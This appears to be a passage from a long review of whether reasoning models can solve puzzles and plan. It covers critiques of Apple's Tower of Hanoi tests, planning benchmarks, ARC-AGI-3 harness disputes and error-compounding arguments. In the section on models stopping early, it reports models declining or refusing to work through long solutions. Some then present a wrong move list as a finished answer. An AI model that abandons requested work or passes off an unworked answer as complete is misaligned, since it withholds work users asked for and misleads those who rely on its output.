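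Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the token limit, and that the first illegal move usually came early in the list of moves. The token counts support their reply, since a list for eight disks takes up 4% of the limit and Khan and colleagues put the thinking for moderately complex puzzles at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, which leaves most of the limit unused.

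Even in the revised range, the 12-disk puzzle may have been too large. Apple told models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their thinking. With 12 disks, a model that did this once and then repeated the list as its answer would need about 82,000 tokens. The output limit could therefore have affected the 12-disk scores, but it could have affected the scores for eight to 11 disks only if a model wrote several full drafts.

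### Models that stop before the limit

A model can also fail by stopping partway through a long answer that would have fit within its output limit. Opus and Lawsen quote a Tower of Hanoi output, posted by a Twitter user, in which the model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". They argue that Apple's scoring could not distinguish a model that could not solve a puzzle from one that declined to write out the full answer.

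Two people who reran Apple's puzzles also saw models avoid working through long solutions. Chan found that, starting at nine disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chat app, regularly refused to try. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave DeepSeek-R1 a ten-disk tower. Early in its thinking, the model noted that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all by hand was "impossible", and began looking for a shortcut. On smaller towers, it remarked that the work would be tedious but carried on.

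This may explain the odd result that the models wrote fewer thinking tokens on the largest puzzles. If a model abandons the step-by-step method at the start, its thinking will be short. Khan and colleagues compare this to a person who sees that a task is beyond them and sensibly stops trying.

A model can stop early however much room is left, so Apple's reply about the output limit does not answer this argument. An early illegal move does not count against the argument either, because a list written without any working would probably go wrong early. Shojaee and colleagues did discard answers that were not in the requested format, which would remove an outright refusal but keep a wrong list of the kind Chan saw.

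Still, the explanation covers only part of the collapse. The change Chan saw in Claude began at nine disks, but Claude was already failing almost every eight-disk puzzle. The evidence also comes from a few people who read individual outputs and did not count how often each model gave up. Goedecke later acknowledged that the best objection to the post was that it focused on the Tower of Hanoi, since models had failed on other puzzles with far fewer moves. A model is unlikely to give up because of length when a solution takes only 11 crossings or 24 checker moves.

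Calling the behaviour good judgement, as Chan does, is also generous. A model that says a list is too long and provides a program has given a useful answer. But if it then adds an incorrect list formatted as a finished solution, it will mislead a user who relies on that list.

### The tower in stages

Asking for a few moves at a time should remove both problems, because no single answer is long. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. They asked for a fixed number of moves, then started a new request from the position the model had reached, and continued until it finished or made a mistake. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

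In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves so far. This setup did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. In most of these trials, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal. They kept using many tokens on puzzles they could not finish, unlike the single models whose token use fell.

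These results are strong evidence that output length doesn't fully explain the failures, and they also weaken the argument about stopping early. They are weaker evidence that the models cannot reason through the puzzle, because dividing the task makes each answer shorter but adds a new source of error. A model starting mid-solution has to work out from the disk positions which part of the recursive plan comes next, whereas it can keep track of the plan when writing one continuous list. Other researchers later solved a tower requiring more than a million moves by asking for one move at a time and voting on each, so dividing the task can work when there is a way to catch errors.

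### Random choices between tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Some critics suggested that over thousands of draws, an unlucky choice would eventually ruin a solution the model could otherwise produce. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Apple had used 1.0.

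Shojaee and colleagues reran the four puzzles with DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, and accuracy still collapsed on all of them. R1 failed at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and at four blocks in Blocks World. With random sampling, it had solved 18.2% and 44.1% of puzzles at those sizes, respectively. The researchers concluded that sampling was not the main cause of the collapse and even helped a little.

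The first conclusion is sound, at least for this model, but the claim that sampling helped is less certain. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, so repeated runs at each puzzle size amount to roughly one attempt. A model with an 18.2% success rate would fail a single attempt about 82% of the time, so the result at eight disks is unsurprising whether or not randomness helps.

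Apple's experiment rules out unlucky token sampling as the explanation, but not a small error rate at each step. A model can make occasional mistakes even without random sampling, because the token it gives the highest probability may be wrong. If that happens once in every hundred moves, long solutions will usually fail at any temperature.

### Asking for the shortest plan

In the corrected comment, Lawsen separately objected to the Blocks World test. Apple's original prompt required the shortest sequence of moves, which can be much harder to find than one that works.

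The four-block puzzle shows the difference. Blocks A and B start on the first stack, with B on top, and C and D start on the second, with D on top. The goal is a single pile on the first stack, reading D, B, C, A from the bottom. An easy method is to move blocks alternately from the two stacks onto the empty third one, in the order D, B, C, A. The pile is then in the right order but on the wrong stack. Moving it block by block to the second stack reverses it, and moving it again to the first stack restores the order. This takes 12 moves, and the same method works for any even number of blocks at three moves per block.

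The shortest plan takes seven moves. It begins by putting B on top of D so that the solver can put A on the empty stack and B on top of A. After that, every block can go straight to its place. The first move looks counterproductive because it covers D, which has to be the first block in the final pile. A solver looking for the minimum has to find this opening and then check that no shorter plan exists.

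In the revised appendix, the Blocks World prompt asks only for a sequence that reaches the goal, although the main text still gives the minimum number of moves as the objective. The objection applies only to this puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues do not include it among the five they answer. Their description of the scoring program mentions only legal moves and the final position, so a longer plan should have counted as correct. The original wording could still have led models to search for a shorter plan or discard one that worked. Measuring the effect would require testing the same models with both prompts.

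### Writing a program for 15 disks

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to solve a tower of 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution. They report very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but give no accuracy figures and acknowledge that they ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Chan and Goedecke also say that models of this generation can write such programs.

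The result is believable because the program is short. It contains the same recursive plan that Apple supplied to the models and takes the number of disks as an input, so it is the same length for 15 disks as for three. A model that knows the general method can write it without working out the 32,767 moves.

Opus and Lawsen took this as proof that the models' reasoning was intact. It does show that the models could write out a method that works at any size, so they did not fail on large towers for lack of one. That fits Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm made no difference. But the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model could have memorized it, so producing it doesn't show whether the model could have worked out the method itself.

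Writing a program that solves the puzzle also doesn't show that a model can make the moves itself, which is the skill Apple tested. A fairer test of understanding would be to ask for a program that solves a puzzle with new rules, so that the model couldn't copy an existing solution.

### Does a fair test allow tools?

Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer went further and argued that the test should have let models run code. In their view, Apple made the models act as "human simulators", writing out thousands of steps that any sensible problem-solver would leave to a computer. They used the term "agentic gap" for the difference between what a model can do with text alone and what it can do with tools.

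They gave o4-mini and the older GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, access to Python. Both then solved River Crossing puzzles with up to five pairs, including the kind that o4-mini had called impossible. They usually wrote a program to search every arrangement. Ten people and a boat can be on two banks in only 2,048 ways, so a computer can do this easily. With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, there are about two trillion arrangements, too many for this method to work.

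On the 20-pair puzzle, GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and presented an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but the model simulated it, found the error, and switched to a method that keeps couples together, which worked. Khan and colleagues saw this as a higher form of reasoning. The evidence is only a handful of chat sessions, and the method o4-mini found is essentially the ferry routine, which needs 37 crossings for 20 pairs. Even so, checking a plan and replacing it when it fails is useful behaviour that Apple's test could not detect.

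Shojaee and colleagues replied that they were studying reasoning rather than whether models could get the right answer. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model's use of one would not show whether it understood the problem. They compared the situation to a maths exam that requires students to integrate by hand even though software can do it. They also cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

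The exam comparison is reasonable, because researchers may want to know what a model can do unaided, and a tool can hide a weakness that matters when no tool is available. The Chinese room is a poor choice for Apple's purposes, because it is about following rules without understanding them, and working through the Tower of Hanoi by hand from a supplied algorithm is that kind of activity. The thought experiment therefore casts as much doubt on success in Apple's test as on success with tools.

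Apple's last argument was that a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps cannot be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. The evidence goes against this for simple programs, because the models wrote correct ones for puzzles they could not complete step by step. Similarly, a person might write a sorting program more reliably than they could sort 10,000 numbers by hand.

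Chan questioned why anyone would judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT already include a code interpreter. Whether the test should allow tools depends on the claim being tested. A test without tools is the wrong way to check whether AI systems can solve large puzzles, but it is necessary for checking whether the network can reliably carry out long procedures in text.

This distinction still holds for newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of two leading models, Sol and Opus, on circuit problems of increasing depth. Without tools, both answered only 3 of 100 correctly at a depth of 127, and at 255 the scores were 1 and 0. All of these requests finished, so the failures were not due to interrupted answers. With a tool for running code, 44 of 50 answers to the deep problems were correct. Collapse without tools therefore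 still occurs in models newer than those Apple tested, but the complete systems that most people use can avoid much of it.

### Verdict on each objection

| Objection | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution | All failures with six or more pairs | Failures with three to five pairs |
| The answer did not fit | Tower of Hanoi failures from 13 disks, and perhaps at 12 | Failures at eight disks, and on puzzles with short solutions |
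| Models stopped early | Probably many failures from nine or ten disks, and some of the fall in thinking tokens | Claude's failures at eight disks, and puzzles with short solutions |
| Random sampling of tokens | Little or nothing, judging from DeepSeek-R1 | Mistakes that occur without random draws |
| The prompt asked for the shortest plan | Possibly some Blocks World failures | The other three puzzles |
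| Models could write a program | Why supplying the algorithm did not help | Why they could not carry it out by hand |
| Models had no tools | Most of the gap between these scores and what complete AI systems can do | Failure at long procedures in text alone |

The critics were right about Apple's largest puzzles, where a score of zero is often no evidence about reasoning. They did not explain the failures on eight disks, three pairs or four checkers of each colour, which were all solvable and fitted easily within the limit. The failures on these smaller puzzles are the best remaining evidence for Apple's conclusion, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with two-person boats suggests that at least one of them was specific to the models of early 2025.

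## How do newer models do on unfamiliar planning problems and games?

Apple's puzzles were old, and nobody outside the companies could tell how often they had appeared in the models' training data. Other researchers have tested newer models on new problems of their own. In planning tests, the model receives all the rules and must find a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games released in March 2026, the model isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by playing.

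### The claim that language models cannot plan

From 2023, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued in a series of studies that language models could not plan. Its test set, PlanBench, included tasks in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle like the one Apple later used. Models of the time could not solve these tasks reliably, though they had at most five blocks and took at most 16 moves (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025).

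The models did worst when researchers replaced familiar names, such as "stack" and "block", with meaningless words. The rules and the solution stay the same, so a program that works from the rules is unaffected. Language models solved almost none of these renamed tasks, and some solved none at all. Critics concluded that the models were matching patterns in familiar text.

Disguising the names in a planning problem is a simple perturbation, because the original method still works. But it removes more help than changing a child's name in a maths problem does. A word like "drive" suggests what a truck is for, and a person given only random strings would also plan more slowly and make more mistakes. A moderate drop in performance would therefore be unsurprising in any solver that uses the meaning of words, but a near-total drop is much harder to explain by the loss of meaning alone.

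### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the tasks in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. One file defines the possible actions. In a delivery problem, it might specify that a truck in one city can drive to another if a road connects them, and that the truck is then in the second city. Another file lists the objects, the starting position and the goal, such as getting a package from Paris to London. The prompt also contained worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt and no tools. A checking program accepted any plan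 that used only legal actions and reached the goal, even if a shorter one existed.

For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible actions, for up to 30 minutes per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, a planner often used as a baseline in earlier studies. GPT-4.1 had solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none.

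| Domain | What the solver must do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
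| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks does not mean much. It is only three percentage points, and a score on 360 tasks has a margin of error of about five points. The lead also depends on which domains are included. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201.

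The models did best where they could repeat a routine. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, which wastes moves but produces a valid plan. It did much worse in Sokoban, where the solver can push a box but never pull it, so one bad push may be impossible to undo.

Still, a model that performs about as well as the best competition programs refutes the critics' claim that language models could not plan at all. Plan length was not an absolute barrier either, since several valid plans had more than 200 steps and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for the lift problem. The classical planners still need far less computation, typically solving a task within seconds on one processor core.

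### What disguised names cost

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
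| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 clearly relied on the names for part of their success. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved only 14 fewer tasks overall when random strings replaced the ordinary names, and solved four more of the Transport tasks. Random strings are very unlikely to make a task easier, and the model attempted each task only once, so the Transport gain is probably due to chance. Chance may also explain some of the overall loss.

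Gemini's written working showed that it often identified a disguised domain from its structure, for example by recognising Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. It regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. It may therefore have used methods it had learned for the familiar versions.

When the tasks were disguised, Gemini solved seven fewer in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the other four (134, down from 141). If recognition were raising the disguised scores, the losses should have been smaller in the domains it recognised. This is fairly good evidence that recognition does not explain its success, although a model could use a resemblance without mentioning it in its working. The tasks were new, but the rules of all eight domains had been public since 2023 at the latest, so a stronger test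 would use previously unpublished rules.

The random strings also made the problems take more work to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more thinking tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may explain some of its failures.

### Why another study still finds collapse

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported that reasoning models' accuracy still fell abruptly as puzzles grew, often by more than half beyond a certain size. They concluded that the models depend on brittle shortcuts. This seems to contradict the planning results, especially since both studies tested Gemini 3 Pro. Differences in grading cannot explain the disagreement, because both teams used programs to check answers and rejected any that broke a rule.

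The choice of models explains a little of it. Utsho and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, three Chinese models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in Apple's study. Their conclusion about reasoning models in general is therefore based partly on models that were well behind the best by 2026.

The tasks also differ. Many of the planning tasks allow a slow but safe routine, like putting every block on the table, but several of the nine puzzles do not. In a Sudoku, every digit must fit its row, column and box at once. In the puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, each letter stands for a different digit, and one wrong digit makes the sum wrong. Utsho and colleagues also used the Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions.

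The way each team reported its results probably matters most. Utsho and colleagues tracked accuracy as each puzzle grew, whereas Corrêa and colleagues counted total successes across tasks ranging from trivial to enormous. Gemini 3 Pro failed 127 of the 360 planning tasks. If most of those were the largest ones, its accuracy would also collapse when plotted against size. Classical planners also run out of time on large problems. LAMA, for example, solved only 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, but this is not evidence that it relies on shortcuts from familiar text.

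Utsho and colleagues assume that a system that really reasons would get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns would fail abruptly. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the chance of solving a tower of n disks is roughly

p^(2^n − 1).

A solver that knows the method but gets one move in a thousand wrong would solve about 77% of eight-disk towers, 36% of ten-disk towers and under 2% of twelve-disk towers. Careful but imperfect execution would therefore also produce an abrupt drop. The collapse point doesn't help separate the two explanations, because it is defined as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and even a gradual decline has such a point.

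### Games without instructions

A planner starts with a complete list of legal actions and their effects. The games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) test whether an AI system can work out such a list for itself, along with what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Nothing happens until the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell.

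There are 135 games, each with at least six levels. The first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine several rules. The designers avoided games that only scaled up a single rule, as Apple's puzzles did. They also left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. To check that luck was not enough, the foundation required that a program making up to a million random moves never beat any level after the first.

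The foundation wanted games unlike anything public because it believed training data had compromised its earlier tests. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the successful solutions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC's colour code does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

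The score measures how few actions a player needs. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than that baseline. Thinking does not count as an action, so a model can think at length before each move without losing points.

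At launch, the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the human figure means that at least two people solved each game, while the AI figure is one system's average efficiency across all of them. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%, which is still far above the early models' scores.

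### Three patterns in 160 failed runs

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the foundation's unpublished games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

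The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but did not work out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combining keys as Breakout. These mistaken comparisons came from pretraining, which also gives reasoning models most of their advantages. This kind of error is new, since the agents that Vicarious tested on altered Breakout had no knowledge of other games.

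The third pattern was winning a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to beat anyway. The next one required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Its first-level win earned it only 2.04% for the game.

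ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail differently. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. ARC Prize did not report how often each error occurred. Its analysis is also less reliable for GPT-5.5, because that model returned no reasoning in the normal test. ARC Prize reran GPT-5.5 in a separate mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking, and the model may have played differently in that mode.

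### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly during 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's memory features.

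The table gives the scores in the standard set-up, most of them reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, next to the higher scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. The earlier Atari agents needed far more practice than people, although GPT-6 Astra also had vast training before its first move.

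Many smaller models still score close to zero. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and the latest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

### The dispute over harnesses

The gap between the two columns comes from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI began the dispute in July, after its staff examined why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. They found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

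OpenAI reran the 25 public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. Since September, ARC Prize has published results from both kinds of harness.

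The comparable scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are 62.7% and 7.8%, as TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness.

OpenAI has the better argument if the aim is to find out whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, which the products people use do not do. A person who forgot their reasoning that often would also struggle. The harness therefore also tests whether a model can write itself good enough notes. That skill is useful, but a low score could mean that the model takes poor notes, not that it cannot learn.

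Some other harnesses supply part of the method as well as memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. It reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, by replaying the games with low scores and keeping the better result. This is stronger evidence about what a complete system can do than about the model, because people chose the strategy.

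The dispute also affects how to interpret the 160 runs. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as expected if the harness had deleted its earlier conclusions. Memory loss explains Opus 4.7's behavior less well, because that model held on to wrong theories for too long. It also can't explain the whole rise in scores, because Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% in the standard harness.

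### Unseen levels or unseen games?

CoinRun agents failed on new levels of a game whose rules they had already practised. In ARC-AGI-3 the whole game is new, so the player has to learn it during the test. A CoinRun agent could not do this because its network stopped changing when training ended. A reasoning model's network is fixed too, but the model can record what it sees in its context and use that to choose later moves. Most early failures on ARC-AGI-3 were failures to learn this way, which is a different problem from overfitting to training levels.

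Opus 4.7's run on ka59 is closer to the old failure of the maze agents, which scored perfectly on mazes they had memorised but failed new ones. The model formed a wrong theory that worked on the first level and broke down on the second. This is less damning than failing a new maze, because later levels in ARC-AGI-3 add new rules on purpose, while the new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones.

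Training on many games may help newer models, as training on thousands of levels helped CoinRun agents. AI companies could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train models on them. The foundation thinks models got similar practice on its earlier puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in 2026 came from such practice and how much from a more general ability to learn new rules.

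The results of smaller models give some reason to suspect practice on the older tests. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its skill at inferring rules from static puzzles evidently did not carry over to the games, although the games also require exploration and memory. The best check for the leading models would be a set of games with a different interface, released after the models finished training. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will test the ability to invent new ideas, so a low score could have other causes.

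## Can small errors at each step explain failure on long tasks?

Reasoning models have failed on large puzzles even when the prompt included a method that works at any size. One possible explanation is that a model that carries out each step correctly almost every time still has hundreds of chances to make a mistake on a task with hundreds of steps. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument about language models before the first reasoning models appeared.

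### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, drew all the texts a language model could produce, token by token, as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, and that a text that leaves it can never return. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

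If the error rate e is 1% per token, the chance of making no errors is about 37% over 100 tokens and 0.004% over 1,000. LeCun called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". On the Lex Fridman Podcast the same month (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he added that they produce one token after another without planning the answer. The first widely used reasoning model arrived six months later. He called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" again in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

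*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the worry that small errors compound over long tasks to an older one about text generators, which learn from correct text but then have to continue their own imperfect text. Ross and Bagnell analysed the same difficulty in systems that copy an expert. The worry about long tasks simplifies it to multiplying together the chances of getting each step right.

The e in LeCun's formula has to count only mistakes that nothing later can repair, and their rate is much harder to measure than the rate of ordinary mistakes. A model that writes out its working can write a wrong figure and later correct it, as a commenter argued in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Such a text never left the tree of correct answers, because it could still reach a correct ending. The formula also holds only if e is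 the same for every token, whatever came before. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in 2024, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

Small errors at each step matter much less if the system can recover from them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a system that moves between two states, on track and off track, and can recover at any step. Suppose it goes off track in 1% of the steps it starts on track, and recovers in 20% of the steps it starts off track. The share of time it spends on track then settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the task. Miranda has in mind systems with an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, which can reject a bad step so that the model tries again. Recovery doesn't help when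 a single wrong step permanently ruins the result, as it did in Apple's scoring of the Tower of Hanoi.

The damage from a mistake may also depend on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an early mistake does mostly local harm if each part of the text depends only on its neighbours. The paper assumes this is true of code. In a poem, where distant parts depend on each other, one mistake can spoil the whole. The assumption about code doesn't always hold for real programs, since a faulty function can break code thousands of lines away.

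### The same formula as good news

The argument works for any unit of work, so let a task have t steps, and let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the model carries out a single step correctly. The chance of completing the task is p^t. To find the longest task a model can complete at a success rate s, call its length H and solve for it:

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 50% success and 99% step accuracy, this gives −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

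| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Any accuracy below 100% limits how long a task a model can reliably complete. To complete a million steps half the time, a model could make only one mistake in about 1.4 million steps. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on short questions, which can look like stalled progress, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

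Both conclusions follow from the formula. They differ on whether error rates will keep falling, which the formula doesn't predict. Both also assume that every step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

### Adding numbers with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "drive" is 40 and "alone" is −15, the correct replies to those two words are 40 and 25. The researchers marked each update separately from the total, so a model that added the right number to a wrong total still got credit for that step.

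They first tested seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, without thinking tokens. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although knowing more facts doesn't help with the task.

If step accuracy were constant, a model with a 50% success rate at 15 turns would get each step right about 95.5% of the time. Measured accuracy instead started near 100% and declined over the turns, even though every step was almost equally hard.

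### Mistakes planted in the record

The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. Since the length of the conversation stayed the same, the mistakes must have caused the extra loss.

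The researchers use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes after its own earlier mistakes appear in its context. Making models bigger fixed the loss of accuracy caused by length alone, but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in their context were correct, but became less accurate as more of those answers were wrong. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most plausible way, and a text full of wrong sums is most plausibly followed by another wrong sum.

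*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) puts the idea into a formula. If the error rate starts at q and each earlier mistake adds c to the chance of another, the error rate at step t is roughly

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1).

With q at 0.1% and c at 0.01, it reaches about 2% by step 300. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit the numbers to data.

Self-conditioning explains little about the failed puzzles. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzles, an answer failed at its first illegal move, and the list of moves contained no mistakes before that point, so imitating earlier mistakes cannot have caused the failure. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model can still recover from an error, because it makes recovery less likely.

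Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using other researchers' notes on why agents had failed. They judged that it resembled about 20% of failures on a test for general assistants, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough, because an agent that keeps repeating a useless action may be stuck for another reason.

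### What thinking changes

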